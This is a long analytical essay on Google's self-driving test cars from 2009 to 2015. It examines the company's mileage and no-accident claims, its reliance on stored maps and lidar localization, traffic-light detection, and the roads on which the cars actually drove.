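# Google's self-driving test cars, 2009–2015: what they could do, how they failed, and how far the published record can be trusted

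## Google's test cars and what the company said about them

The Google self-driving car project began in 2009 as a research program and tested computer-driven cars on public roads, mostly in California, with a trained person at the wheel. It became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. From October 2010 onward, Google and its engineers reported a rising total of miles the cars had driven themselves, and in August 2012 the company added that there had been no accidents "under computer control". For several years, those two statements were most of the information the public had. Google compiled both from its own logs and gave its first systematic account of the cars' failures only in December 2015, because California required one.

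### Where the project came from

The project grew out of a series of races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in the 2000s. *ELC: Google learns to drive* (Jake Edge, 2013) reports a talk on these races by Andrew Chatham, an engineer who had worked on Google's cars since 2009. In the first race, on a 150-mile course in the Mojave Desert, the winning vehicle went seven miles. The next year five teams finished. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, which had four-way stops but no traffic lights.

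Google then hired many of the people who had done well. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won the 2005 race, led the project and announced it on October 9, 2010, in a Google blog post, *What we're driving at* (2010). He named three colleagues: Chris Urmson, technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007; Mike Montemerlo, who had led the software work on Stanford's 2005 car; and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-driving motorcycle. The CMU Robotics Institute (2010) put the team at roughly 15 people, eight of them with past or current ties to Carnegie Mellon.

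Mark Harris's *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car* describes an origin that Google's official history leaves out. Levandowski had co-founded 510 Systems, a small Berkeley company that made mapping equipment. In 2008 it turned a Toyota Prius into a self-driving car within a few weeks for a television show. The car delivered a pizza from San Francisco across the Bay Bridge, along a route the company had mapped beforehand, with the traffic cleared and police alongside. It then scraped a wall on an exit ramp because its computer had not been given the car's dimensions. Within months Google's founders were funding a project led by Thrun and Levandowski, and 510 Systems did almost all of its hardware integration while Google wrote the software. Google bought the company in October 2011, never announced the purchase, and had some employees sign agreements not to discuss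 it.

This may be why accounts differ on the starting date. Levandowski gave it as 2008 on The Diane Rehm Show (2012), an American radio program, while Google's own reports count from 2009. The date hardly matters for the safety record, but the omission matters a little more, because it shows that Google could publish an account that was accurate in every statement and still left out a large piece.

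### The cars and the people in them

Clint Boulton (2010) reported in *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles* that the first fleet consisted of six Priuses and an Audi TT, but Carnegie Mellon counted eight cars. Google wrote in *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* that by August 2012 it had about a dozen cars on the road at any given time and had begun to add a Lexus SUV, the RX450h. According to Harris, Google was phasing out the Priuses by that summer. In 2014 The Atlantic Cities put the fleet at about two dozen.

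In May of that year Google also announced, in *Just press go*, that it was building small prototypes with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. A year later Urmson (2015) wrote in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* that a few of them would leave the test track that summer. By the end of October 2015 Google had 48 cars (23 Lexuses and 25 prototypes), according to The Next Web's *Google had nearly 50 self-driving cars on the road in October* (2015). Eight were in Austin, Texas, and the others were in Mountain View, California.

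Thrun wrote in the 2010 announcement, "Our cars are never unmanned." A trained driver sat behind the wheel and could take control "as easily as one disengages cruise control". A second person watched the software from the passenger seat, according to the same post, quoted in TechRadar's *Google testing self-driving car*. The crew also took notes. Wired's *Let the Robot Drive* (2012) describes a ride with Urmson on which a vague pink object appeared on the shoulder of a freeway. It was a chunk of foam insulation, and the crew entered it as debris to help the software interpret the laser data. In August 2012 Google announced that team members would soon use the cars alone, for things like commuting, while still sitting in the driver's seat. By 2014 the driver could take control by pressing a red button or tapping the brake, The Jordan Times reported.

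Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, sat in the driver's seat of a Google Prius in 2012, with a Google test driver in the car and a police escort outside. In the fall of 2015 he rode on public roads with nobody else in the car. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes that trip as the first fully driverless ride on public roads anywhere. A person was therefore ready at the controls for practically all the miles Google had reported up to then.

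Google was slow to publicly define its unit of measurement. Google (2015) wrote in its first monthly report that in autonomous mode "the software is driving the vehicle" and the drivers are not touching the manual controls. An *autonomous mile* is therefore a mile in which the computer steers, brakes and accelerates, whether or not someone is ready to step in. The *test driver* is the trained person at the wheel who watches the car and takes control when needed (Google usually wrote "safety driver"). A *takeover* is any switch from computer to human control, whether the computer or the driver starts it, and for any reason.

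The last definition is deliberately wide, because a driver may take over even when the car is not about to make a mistake. Brad Templeton wrote in *Google Robocars* that the drivers had instructions to take over if they had any doubt. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* retold a New York Times reporter's 2010 ride, during which the person at the wheel took over twice, once when a cyclist ran a red light and once when a car ahead stopped and began to back into a parking space. The software might have handled either situation. Taking over so readily makes testing safer, but it also makes the record of takeovers harder to interpret.

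### The published totals

Before the monthly reports of 2015, Google gave the total irregularly, in blog posts, conference talks and answers to reporters. John Markoff broke the story in The New York Times' *Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic* (2010) on the same weekend as Thrun's announcement. Thrun gave the total the following March in a TED talk, *Google's driverless car*, which the Los Angeles Times' *Google's Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun* (2011) places in Long Beach, California. A Google spokesperson gave the Los Angeles Times (2011) the next figure while explaining a collision in Mountain View. PhysOrg's *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011) gave another in reporting a keynote by Thrun and Urmson at a robotics conference. The figure in PBS NewsHour's *Data shows self-driving Google cars safer than its human-operated counterpart*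 (2013) accompanied another of Urmson's conference talks. The April 2014 total comes from Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car*.

| Date | Miles | Wording that went with the figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | more than 140,000 | "with only occasional human control" | The New York Times |
| March 2011 | 140,000 | "without a person in the loop" | Thrun, TED talk |
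| August 2011 | more than 160,000 | driven autonomously, "without incident" | Google spokesperson, Los Angeles Times |
| October 2011 | over 190,000 | "with only occasional human intervention" | *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* |
| August 2012 | more than 300,000 | "miles of testing"; no accident "under computer control" | Google, blog |
| February 2013 | 400,000 | "automated driving", always with a human on board | Chatham, in Edge |
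| October 2013 | "hundreds of thousands" | on public roads, Prius and Lexus cars | PBS NewsHour |
| April 2014 | nearly 700,000 | "autonomous miles" | Google, blog |
| June 3, 2015 | 1,011,338 | "autonomous mode"; another 796,250 in "manual mode" | Google, monthly report |
| November 2015 | 1,268,108 | "Autonomous" mode, since 2009 | The Next Web, from Google's October report |

The first two rows give the same mileage, but the descriptions of it are hard to reconcile. Markoff reported that people had occasionally taken control during those 140,000 miles, and that the cars had covered only 1,000 miles without any intervention. Thrun told his audience that the car "just drives itself", which is defensible if he meant that no person steered while the computer was steering. But his listeners were unlikely to guess that a trained driver sat at the wheel the whole time and sometimes took control.

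The 300,000 "miles of testing" that Google reported in August 2012 were probably all autonomous, though the phrase could in principle include miles driven by people. People also drove the test cars a lot. When Google first separated the two kinds of mile, in June 2015, human driving made up 44 percent of the fleet's 1.8 million miles. But if that share had applied in 2012, only about 168,000 of the 300,000 miles would have been autonomous, fewer than the total from October 2011. Chatham's 400,000 miles of "automated driving" six months later also fit a purely autonomous count.

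The later figures are also consistent. Between June 3 and the end of October 2015 the total rose by 256,770 miles, or about 12,000 a week, and Google had said in June that its pace was roughly 10,000 a week. None of this verifies the logs, which Google kept, but there is no sign in the published numbers that it inflated the count.

The phrase "under computer control" in Google's 2012 post excludes every crash in which a person was driving, and Google had by then attributed the August 2011 collision to a human driver. The post also gives no rule for classifying a crash that happens a second or two after a person takes over from the computer.

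### What the engineers claimed, and what they conceded

The company also made much broader statements about what the cars could do. In the TED talk, Thrun spoke of cars that "can drive anywhere by themselves", on "any street in California". Strictly speaking, he was describing his team's goal. But he went straight on to the 140,000 miles the cars had driven and the joggers, toll booths and mountain roads they had encountered, so the audience had good reason to think the cars could already drive anywhere.

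Bryant Walker Smith's essay *Driving at Perfection*, published through Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in March 2012, quoted two stronger claims, that "nothing is going to catch this car by surprise" and that the car "always does the right thing". Smith attributed them to unnamed people close to Google's project, so they are poor evidence of the company's official position. He objected that systems fail, as engineers know, and asked how many miles it would take to support even a more modest claim.

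Members of the team, sometimes including those who had made these claims, were often more careful. *How Google's self-driving car works*, by Erico Guizzo, reports that Thrun and Urmson listed the cars' reliability among the remaining challenges in their 2011 keynote to roboticists. According to Driverless Future's summary of an April 2012 television interview, Thrun suggested that the cars had not quite reached the level of an attentive human driver. Levandowski told The Diane Rehm Show that September that the system was more reliable than people "for some scenarios but not all scenarios". In the same conversation, he said he expected the public to be able to buy such a car in less than five years.

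Google itself published caveats prominently. In the August 2012 post, the paragraph after the no-accident claim says the cars had yet to master snow-covered roads, temporary construction signals and "other tricky situations". Google told Nevada officials that year that the cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, according to Business Insider's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Not Always So Hands Off*. Chatham said in February 2013 that the team had not tried snow, and explained that snowbanks show up in the laser data as giant walls of water.

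Google's most telling concession came in April 2014, when it wrote that it still had to teach the car more streets in Mountain View "before we tackle another town". Three years after Thrun's talk, the car was still a long way from being able to drive on any street in California. The Associated Press, in *Google: Driverless cars are mastering city streets* (2014), reported that the cars also needed human help with turning right on red, with rain and fog, and with the gestures drivers use to wave one another in. The company's posts gave a fair idea of these limits to anyone who read them to the end, but its talks and headline numbers did not.

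### What a mileage total leaves out

A total of autonomous miles records how far the computer drove, and takeovers reduce it only slightly. Suppose a car makes a 100-mile trip at 30 miles an hour and the test driver takes control ten times, for a minute each time. The human drives five miles, and the trip adds 95 autonomous miles to the total. A trip with no takeovers would add 100. The two figures are almost the same, though the difference between the trips would matter a great deal to anyone thinking of removing the driver.

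The total also counts city and freeway miles equally, although Google wrote in 2014 that a mile of city driving is much harder for the car than a mile of freeway driving. When the Associated Press asked how many of the 700,000 miles had been on city streets, Google answered "more than 10,000", and Urmson said a more exact number would not be easy to calculate.

The 2015 total of 1.27 million miles combines driving by Priuses, Lexuses and prototypes over six years of changing software. In the 2014 post, Google wrote that its cars could now handle thousands of city situations that "would have stumped us two years ago". If so, the miles from 2010 and 2011, whether they went well or badly, are weak evidence of how the 2014 cars drove.

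For the engineers the miles had a value that does not depend on any of this. They stored the data from every journey, Chatham explained, and replayed it whenever the code changed, to find out whether the new version did something worse than the old one. A large and varied collection of real traffic is very useful for that purpose. It becomes an argument about safety only with several further facts, which the totals do not contain:

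1. How did the cars find their way, and how much did they rely on maps that Google had made of each road in advance?
2. On which roads, and in what weather, did they drive themselves?
3. How often did a person take over, and which takeovers did Google report?
4. What had gone wrong in the cases it did report?
5. Which crashes did the company count, and which did the words "under computer control" exclude?
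6. How many miles would the cars have to drive before a clean record proved much?
7. Which human drivers, on which roads, make a fair comparison?

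## How the cars drove: stored maps, sensors and position

Google's cars could drive themselves only on roads that the company had already mapped in detail. A person first drove the route in a car fitted with sensors. Computers and people then turned the sensor recordings into a *stored map* of the road's lanes, signs, traffic lights and surrounding surfaces. When a car later drove the route by itself, its software compared live sensor readings with the map to work out the car's position, a step engineers call *localization*. The software also used the map for information that would have been hard to get from the sensors alone, such as which traffic light applied to which lane.

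The cars could drive themselves only where Google had already mapped the exact route, driveways included, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014). Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* (2011) reported that casual observers often missed this dependence on stored maps. The miles in Google's totals were therefore driven on mapped roads, and they are weak evidence of how the cars would have done anywhere else.

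### Making the map

Guizzo's 2011 report, reposted by Green Car Reports, describes Google engineers driving each route one or more times to collect data. By 2014, according to MIT Technology Review, a special sensor vehicle made several passes, and computers and people then went over the data meter by meter. This process took far more effort than making an ordinary Google map. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) adds that a mapping team labeled features that mattered for driving, such as driveways, fire hydrants and intersections.

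Several passes are better than one because a car that stands at the curb in one recording and is gone in the next is evidently not part of the road. Brad Templeton, who had worked with Google's team, gave this and other reasons in *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (2014). A data center can use as much computing time on a stretch of road as it needs, which a moving car cannot. People can also check the doubtful spots without hurrying, then drive the road again to test the result.

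In a 2013 talk reported by Edge, Chatham said the finished map had a base layer with a resolution of 10 centimeters, plus altitude data, and a layer of logical information on top, such as where the roads ran. The altitude data helped the software recognize trees beside the road and plan its acceleration on hills. Search Engine Land's *Google “Mapping” Real World With Incredible Precision For Self-Driving Cars* quotes a later interview with The Atlantic, in which Chatham said the map included the height of the traffic signals, the exact position of the curbs, and things nobody can see on the road, such as implied speed limits. When a reporter for The Atlantic Cities rode in the car in 2014, it kept to the exact speed limit because the limit was on the map.

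Chatham presented this as a compromise between two older ideas. One puts all the intelligence in the car, which then has no advance information about the road and tends to drive slowly and cautiously. The other puts the intelligence in the road, which allows a simpler car but requires somebody to pay for special roads before there are any cars to use them. Google left the road unchanged and put the extra information in the car, creating what Chatham called a "virtual infrastructure".

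Urmson told Scientific American that computers lack common sense, and that mapping in advance was "a way to bootstrap some common sense into the car". People approaching an unfamiliar intersection have a good idea of where the lights and crosswalk will be, because they have driven through thousands of others. The software had no such experience, so Google gave it the locations for each intersection. This was a narrow kind of common sense, since the map covered only things that stay put. It couldn't help the car judge whether a box in the lane was empty or whether a person on the curb was about to cross.

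### Finding the car's position

A map with 10-centimeter detail is useful only if the software can locate the car on it with similar precision, which GPS cannot provide. Chatham called the GPS data "awful", with errors of 5 meters on a good day and 30 meters at other times. A typical American freeway lane is about 3.7 meters wide, so a 5-meter error is enough to put the car in the wrong lane or, on a two-way street, in oncoming traffic.

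The car made up the difference with *lidar*, a spinning laser sensor on the roof that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by timing how long each pulse takes to bounce back. Google's unit had 64 beams. According to Chatham, it turned ten times a second and measured 100,000 points per turn, each to within 5 centimeters. *Look, No Hands* (Naone, 2011) gives its range as about 70 meters. At 30 miles an hour, the car moved about 1.3 meters during each turn. A wheel sensor and gyroscopes also tracked its movement.

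Google's 2016 post covers the matching of live data to the map in one sentence and gives the resulting position as accurate to within 10 centimeters. *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (2010), by Levinson and Thrun at Stanford, describes the method much more fully. It extended the technique in *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments* (2007), by Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun. Thrun and Montemerlo were on the Google team in 2010, and the Stanford car, like Google's, carried a 64-beam lidar. The Stanford figures show what the technique could do, but they don't establish how well Google's cars did it, because Google's software may have differed in the details.

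The Stanford map was a picture of the ground in infrared, divided into squares of 15 centimeters. For each square it stored the average brightness of the laser reflections and how much that brightness varied. As the car drove, the software built a second picture of the same kind from the latest laser readings. It then slid the live picture over the stored one, trying every shift within several meters of the GPS position, and scored each shift by how well the two agreed:

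```
score(x, y) = exp( -(x² + y²) / 2σ² )  ×  product over all squares of [ exp( -(m - z)² / 2(a + b)² ) ]^α
```

Here *x* and *y* are the shift from the GPS position, and σ is the uncertainty of the GPS. For each square, *m* is the brightness on the map, *z* is the brightness in the live data, and *a* and *b* are their standard deviations. Shifts score lower if they are far from the GPS position or put bright paint where the map has dark asphalt.

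The term *a + b* makes the method tolerant of traffic. Take a square where the map's brightness is 200 and the live reading is 50. If the readings on both occasions were steady, with standard deviations of 10, the square contributes a factor of practically zero and all but rules out that shift. But if cars kept passing over the square during mapping, its standard deviation might be 65. The same disagreement then gives a factor of about 0.14, which the other squares can easily outweigh. (These brightness values are invented.)

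The exponent α, a number below 1, is needed because the squares do not provide independent evidence. A small calibration error in the laser affects many of them at once. Without the exponent, the software would count one error as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence and assign far too much certainty to its estimate.

To test the method, Levinson and Thrun mapped a large city block in July and drove around it three times in September, for about ten minutes in dense traffic. The typical sideways error fell from 66 centimeters to 9, and the error along the road from 87 centimeters to 12. The starting errors were much smaller than Chatham's 5 to 30 meters because the Stanford car combined a high-end GPS unit with motion sensors. Levinson and Thrun had no surveyed record of the car's true position, so they compared the live result with a slower calculation that used over 100 times as much data.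 Both used the same laser, so the comparison would have missed any error they shared.

The car also drove itself around a four-mile loop, on roads as narrow as 10 feet and in rush-hour traffic, without anyone intervening. It had no localization failures in several hundred miles on city streets. This is good evidence that the method worked in ordinary conditions, even with a map two months old, but the distance is too short to say much about rare failures. At a demonstration in Manhattan, the car stayed in its lane although the surroundings had changed considerably since they were mapped. Levinson and Thrun conceded that severe enough changes in the weather or road layout could still defeat the method.

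### What the other sensors added

The map also made it easier to pick out moving objects. If the stored map has a mailbox at a certain spot and the lidar detects something mailbox-sized there, the software can probably treat it as stationary, but the same shape two meters away, where the map has only sidewalk, may be a person. Guizzo's report describes this as one of the main uses of the earlier recordings.

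Lidar had limited reach and trouble with rain. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers lidar's 70-meter range in about 2.4 seconds, which leaves little time to respond to a stopped vehicle. Google therefore added four radars, three at the front and one at the back, which reached about 150 meters by the time of the ride described in The Atlantic Cities. Radar locates objects less precisely than lidar, but it can detect a vehicle hidden behind another one. It also measures speed directly, because the frequency of the returning signal shifts when an object moves toward or away from the car. According to Physics Today's *Self-driving cars find their way in the world* (2019), radar works in rain and snow that can blind lidar.

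The camera, mounted near the rear-view mirror, looked mainly for traffic lights and other things that people had designed to be obvious, with known shapes and likely positions. Chatham said that computer vision in general was still an unsolved problem, but that the car did not need to solve it. By 2014 the camera had more uses. During the Atlantic Cities ride, the software recognized a cyclist's outstretched arm as a turn signal, though Google had staged that encounter for the reporter.

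After locating the car and listing the objects around it, the software estimated what each object would do next, planned a path, and steered and braked to follow it. Chatham summed up the planning in two rules: stay close to the center of the lane unless something is blocking it, and do not hit the car in front. The software got the lane's location from the map.

### Reading a traffic light

Traffic lights show most clearly how the map helped the car and what could go wrong. Lidar and radar cannot tell red from green, so the car had to rely on the camera. Peter Norvig, Google's head of research, explained in The New York Times' *Google’s Road Map to Global Domination* that a computer has difficulty picking a traffic light out of a street scene and judging its color, but finds it trivially easy to judge the color of a light whose location it already has.

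*Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) describes how Google's cars used this. A patent on the same work, *Traffic signal mapping and detection* (Fairfield, Urmson and Thrun, 2014), sets out the steps. Its first filing was in January 2010, so the idea dates from the project's earliest period.

To map traffic lights, a car with a camera drives through an intersection and records its position and direction with each picture. The software searches the pictures for red, yellow and green objects of about the right size and shape, and discards those that turn out to be something else, such as brake lights. It identifies the same light in two or more pictures and calculates where the light hangs.

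The calculation works because the car has moved between the pictures. Suppose the light is 1 meter above the camera for every 10 meters of distance in the first picture, and 1 meter above for every 5 in a second picture taken 25 meters further on. Either picture alone could show a low light nearby or a high light far away, but the two together fit only a light 5 meters above the camera and 50 meters ahead of where the first picture was taken. The software also compares the light's position with the map of lanes to decide which lane it controls, which matters at intersections where the left-turn lane has its own signal.

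When the car later approaches the intersection by itself, the software uses the car's position and the map to predict where the light should appear in the camera image. It searches a box somewhat larger than the light, to allow for errors, and reads the color of what it finds there. Placing the box correctly depends on accurate localization. If the estimated heading is off by one degree, a light 50 meters away will appear almost 90 centimeters to the side of its predicted place. If the software relied on GPS alone and its position was off by 5 meters, the box could easily be over a different light.

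Fairfield and Urmson used these methods to map more than four thousand traffic lights and to detect lights on thousands of drives through intersections. This was a substantial trial on real roads, and the same system did both the mapping and the detection. The counts show how much the team used the system, but not how often it made errors.

If the camera finds nothing in the box, the patent has the software assume a default color, yellow in one version and red in another, and the car slows down for either. This supports an argument that failures at traffic lights will usually be safe. Most approaches have more than one light, so to run a red, the car would have to miss every red light that applied to its lane and also detect a green that was not there. If it only missed the red lights, it would slow down.

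The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether the failures have separate causes. In an invented example, the camera misses each of two lights once in every 100 approaches. If the misses are independent, the camera will miss both lights on 1 approach in 10,000. But if the cause is the sun shining from behind the intersection, it will probably wash out both lights at once, and the camera will miss both on close to 1 approach in 100. Even if sun glare causes only half of the misses, the camera will miss both lights about once in 200 approaches, 50 times as often as if the misses were independent. Urmson confirmed in 2014 that glare was a real difficulty.

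A few thousand drives would be enough to distinguish these cases. In 3,000 approaches, the car would miss both lights about 30 times if the misses always happened together, and probably never if they were independent. So the team could have measured the effect of shared causes with the data it had, but it had too little data to measure truly rare failures.

Running a red light is supposed to take two errors, a missed red and a false green, but both can have the same cause. If the heading estimate is wrong, the search box may miss the red light for the car's own lane and land on a green one for the next lane. If the map assigns a light to the wrong lane, the car can go when it should stop even though the camera reads every color correctly. The version that defaults to yellow has another weakness. A car close to an intersection when the light turns yellow may be right to continue, as the Google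 car did during the Atlantic Cities ride because braking would have been more dangerous. A planner that allows this could in principle treat a missed red as a yellow and drive through without any false green. Defaulting to red is safer in that situation but causes more hard braking at green lights, with human drivers following behind.

This works only if the traffic light is on the map. If it isn't, the software has no box to search and no default color.

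### When the road no longer matched the map

The effect of a road change on the car depended on what had changed. Urmson told Scientific American in 2011 that if the road stayed where it was but the highway department moved the lanes half a lane to the left, "that would probably confuse the car today". The Stanford results suggest that localization can survive a good deal of change, because it draws on the whole surface around the car. After such a shift, the car may still have its position right to within 10 centimeters but steer for the center of the old lane.

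Google was working on how to detect changes to the road by September 2012, when it filed the patent *Systems and methods for determining whether a driving environment has changed* (Ferguson and Dolgov, 2015). According to the patent, construction or an accident can make the stored map wrong, and the car must then be able to drive safely without it. The proposed software compares where certain objects should be with where the sensors detect them. It combines several measures of the mismatch into a probability that the road has changed, and acts once that probability passes a threshold.

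One measure is not enough to tell a moved lane line from a measurement error. Suppose the software checks a lane line at many points. If every point is 1.8 meters to the left of its place on the map, the largest deviation, the average deviation and the average with left and right counted as opposite signs will all be 1.8 meters, which suggests that the lane has moved. If the points are 10 centimeters off, some to the left and some to the right, the signed average is near zero, which points to ordinary measurement noise. If a single point is far off and the rest are in place, the largest deviation is high but the average is low, perhaps because the laser hit something else. The patent doesn't show that the cars used this method or how well it worked, but it does confirm that Google considered outdated maps a safety problem during the years of its no-accident claims.

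A new traffic light was a more serious problem than a moved lane. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2014 that the car would not obey a light that had appeared overnight, and would slow down or stop only if its sensors detected traffic or an obstacle in its path. This gave some protection, but lights are often installed because drivers cannot see cross traffic in time, and the laser on the car's roof could not detect traffic behind a building either. According to the same article, a car that encountered an unexpected permanent structure, such as a light pole or a sign, sent an alert and some data to Google's mapping team. A car might therefore have detected and reported a new traffic light's pole but still driven through the red light.

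The cars did better with stop signs. Google had once considered mapping all the world's stop signs, a spokeswoman told the Associated Press in April 2014, but by then the software could recognize them, including those that school crossing guards hold up. Google had introduced the feature for temporary signs at construction sites. At an unmapped four-way stop, the car might drive slowly and with extra caution. Google told MIT Technology Review that the cars identified almost all unmapped stop signs and would remain safe if they missed one, because they always monitored other traffic and pedestrians.

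The Atlantic Cities reporter saw the car fail to get around a blocked lane on a public road and then succeed in a staged test on the same ride. On West Middlefield Road in Mountain View, about a dozen cones guided traffic to the right. The car slowed, announced that the lane was blocked, and made several false starts without merging, although no cars were coming up behind. The test driver, Brian Torcellini, took the wheel and steered around the cones. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's software lead, thought the software had detected the cones correctly but had been too conservative to change lanes. In the later staged test, the car merged out of a lane blocked by cones. It also stopped for a worker with a STOP sign and drove on when he turned it to SLOW. On the road, the car had trouble deciding where to go once the mapped lane was closed, and the staged test was apparently easier.

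### The argument over depending on maps

John Leonard, a professor at MIT who led its team in DARPA's 2007 race, admired what Google had achieved. But because people had picked out the stop signs and crosswalks on its maps in advance, he told Scientific American, it was very different from turning a robot loose with little prior information. Much of his own research was on simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a robot builds its map as it goes, though he did not claim that this would solve everything. More than 15 years earlier, he recalled, a team had crossed the United States in an autonomous vehicle that covered 98.2 percent of the way without human intervention. He thought the remaining 1.8 percent called for a kind of common-sense reasoning that no amount of mapping could supply. Urmson used "common sense" in nearly the opposite way. Both views have merit, because a map can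 supply the expectations a local driver would have but can't help with an event that nobody expected.

Alberto Broggi, who studied autonomous driving at the University of Parma, worried more specifically about how a system that depends on maps would respond when a route had changed. Google replied to such concerns that the sensors watched for traffic regardless of what the map contained, and that the cars' alerts kept the map up to date. At that time Google had mapped only a few thousand miles of road, but Urmson told MIT Technology Review that his team saw no particular obstacles to mapping the whole country. By 2020, a car that detected a change could reroute itself and share the information with the rest of the fleet in real time (Waymo, 2020).

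Templeton made the best case for maps. He argued that any software able to build a correct model of the road while driving could build a better one from several recordings, with more computing power and with people to check it. A map would therefore help even a car that could drive without one. Only the first car to reach an unreported construction zone would have to cope with an outdated map, because it would warn the others.

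He guessed that road authorities would have 99 percent of construction zones in their databases before work began. Of the first cars to reach the other zones, he guessed that 90 percent would have a passenger who could point out the way, and that 99 percent of the empty ones would have a data link to a human helper. That would leave 1 zone in 100,000 where the first car had no help. By his estimate, the car could find its own way 99.9 percent of the time, so it would have to give up and pull over in only 1 zone in 100 million.

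Templeton invited readers to change his figures, and most of them can be quite far off without changing his conclusion. Multiplying them together is more questionable, as with the two traffic lights, because a remote road with no data link is also a likely place for unreported roadwork and poor lane markings. His calculation also covers only cars that recognize they are confused and stop, which leaves out a car that drives through a new red light without noticing anything wrong.

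The argument about the first car also depends on a large fleet. In 2014 Google's fleet was still so small that there was often no other Google car ahead to discover a change, and the test driver had to deal with it, as on West Middlefield Road.

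## Checking where and in what weather the cars drove

Google published its mileage totals without a breakdown by road, speed or weather. A reader has to work out the cars' *operating conditions* (the roads, weather, speeds and situations in which Google let them drive themselves) from blog posts, interviews and a few public records. A clean record is evidence only about the conditions it comes from, so a hundred thousand miles on dry freeways would give little idea of how a car would manage a side street in snow.

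### The highway years

At the start of the project in early 2009, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, challenged the engineers to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). The routes included areas around San Francisco Bay, Los Angeles and Lake Tahoe. The team also had to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, and it met both goals within 18 months, according to The Atlantic Cities' *The First Look at How Google's Self-Driving Car Handles City Streets*.

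When Thrun announced the project in October 2010, he named the most striking drives. He said the cars had gone from Mountain View to Santa Monica and on to Hollywood Boulevard, down Lombard Street in San Francisco, across the Golden Gate Bridge, along the Pacific Coast Highway and all the way around Lake Tahoe (quoted in Lake Tahoe News, 2010).

The ten 100-mile routes total 1,000 miles, the same distance that The New York Times reported that month as driven without any intervention. The two figures probably describe the same drives. If so, the successful runs made up less than 1 percent of the 140,000 miles, though practice would have added more miles on the same routes. Completing a route also doesn't show how often the car failed first, and a team that can keep trying will eventually complete most routes.

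Most of the other miles came from highways. The Atlantic Cities reported that the car was at first driven almost entirely on them, and after finishing the ten routes the team spent the next couple of years on freeways. Urmson considered freeways a "simpler problem" than city streets. A mistake at high speed can do more damage, but all the traffic moves in one direction and mostly makes small changes in speed and position, which programmers can easily model. Freeways also have no cyclists, pedestrians or blind corners.

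A Google spokesperson told Talking Points Memo for its August 2012 article *Google's Self-Driving Cars Log 300,000 Miles, Next Up* that the cars had done some driving in Nevada, Florida and Washington, D.C., but that most of the testing was in California, where the team worked.

### The move to city streets

In April 2014 Google wrote that it had shifted its focus to city streets "over the last year". The Atlantic Cities put the change about six months earlier. Either way, the shift had barely changed the overall mix of miles. According to Insurance Journal's *Now Mastering City Streets* (2014), an Associated Press story, Google said that the vast majority of its 700,000 autonomous miles were on freeways and about 10,000, or 1.4 percent, were on city streets.

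The figure of 10,000 city miles is hard to reconcile with the rest of Google's account. Chatham gave a total of 400,000 miles in February 2013, so the cars added about 300,000 in the 14 months to April 2014, most of which came after the change of focus. Even if all 10,000 city miles fell in that period, about 97 percent of the new miles came from other roads. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour in town and 60 elsewhere (both speeds are guesses), they would have spent about 670 hours in town and 4,800 on other roads, or only 12 percent of their time in town. But The Atlantic Cities reported that by the spring of 2014 all of the roughly two dozen cars spent most of their time on surface streets.

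The fleet may have moved into town only in the last few months of that period. Employees' commutes, which Google had announced in August 2012, could have kept adding freeway miles while the engineers worked on something else. The figure may also be too low, since Urmson admitted that an exact one would be difficult to calculate. In any of these cases, Google's description of what the engineers were working on does not reliably show where the cars drove their miles.

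Freeway miles still made up more than half of the total in October 2015, so a reader who took "1.2 million miles" to mean city driving was wrong about most of them. If 690,000 of the first 700,000 miles were on freeways, then freeways accounted for at least 54 percent of the 1,268,108 miles driven by the end of that month, even if the cars never used a freeway again. With no further freeway driving, the share would have fallen to 49 percent by the end of January 2016, when Google reported a total of 1,419,672 miles. If the cars had really driven 50,000 city miles by April 2014, five times the figure Google gave, the freeway share in October 2015 would still have been at least 51 percent.

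### Mountain View and Austin

Most of the city driving took place in Mountain View. Fortune (2015) reported that 40 of Google's 48 cars were there in October 2015 and the other eight were in Austin. By the end of January 2016, Mountain View had 41 of 55 cars, and Austin's share had grown to a quarter. These figures count cars rather than miles, but they suggest that most of the new miles came from Mountain View.

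The fleet was also becoming slower. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the prototypes Google showed in May 2014 had a top speed of 25 miles an hour. If later prototypes had the same limit, more than half of the October 2015 fleet could not have driven on a freeway.

Testing in Austin added less variety than one might expect from a second city. According to *Here's how Google's self-driving car experiment is going in Austin* (Korosec, 2015), Google considered conditions there similar to those in Mountain View, apart from horizontal street signs and many more deer. The similarity made it easier to start testing in Austin, but it also means we can learn little from two accident-free months there about how the cars would drive in a city like Boston.

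The Atlantic Cities described Mountain View as having 74,000 people and the feel of a college town. Its reporter wondered whether a car that drove so defensively would ever get moving in the packed traffic of San Francisco or New York. In the spring of 2014, Google had yet to cover all of Mountain View but hoped to do so by the end of that summer.

### What "99 percent of the country" means

MIT Technology Review opened an August 2014 article by claiming that Google's car still could not drive itself in 99 percent of the country. The percentage makes sense as a statement about stored maps, which the cars needed to drive themselves. The article said Google had mapped "only a few thousand miles of roadway". The Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics 2014* (2015) gives the official length of all public roads in the United States as 4,177,074 miles, so the maps covered less than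 1 percent of them.

The mapped share was just under 0.1 percent if "a few thousand" means 4,000 miles, and about 0.05 percent if it means 2,000. The magazine's 99 percent therefore understated the unmapped share, and 99.9 percent would have been closer. To map even 1 percent, Google would have needed about 42,000 miles, nearly the length of the whole Interstate system (47,662 miles).

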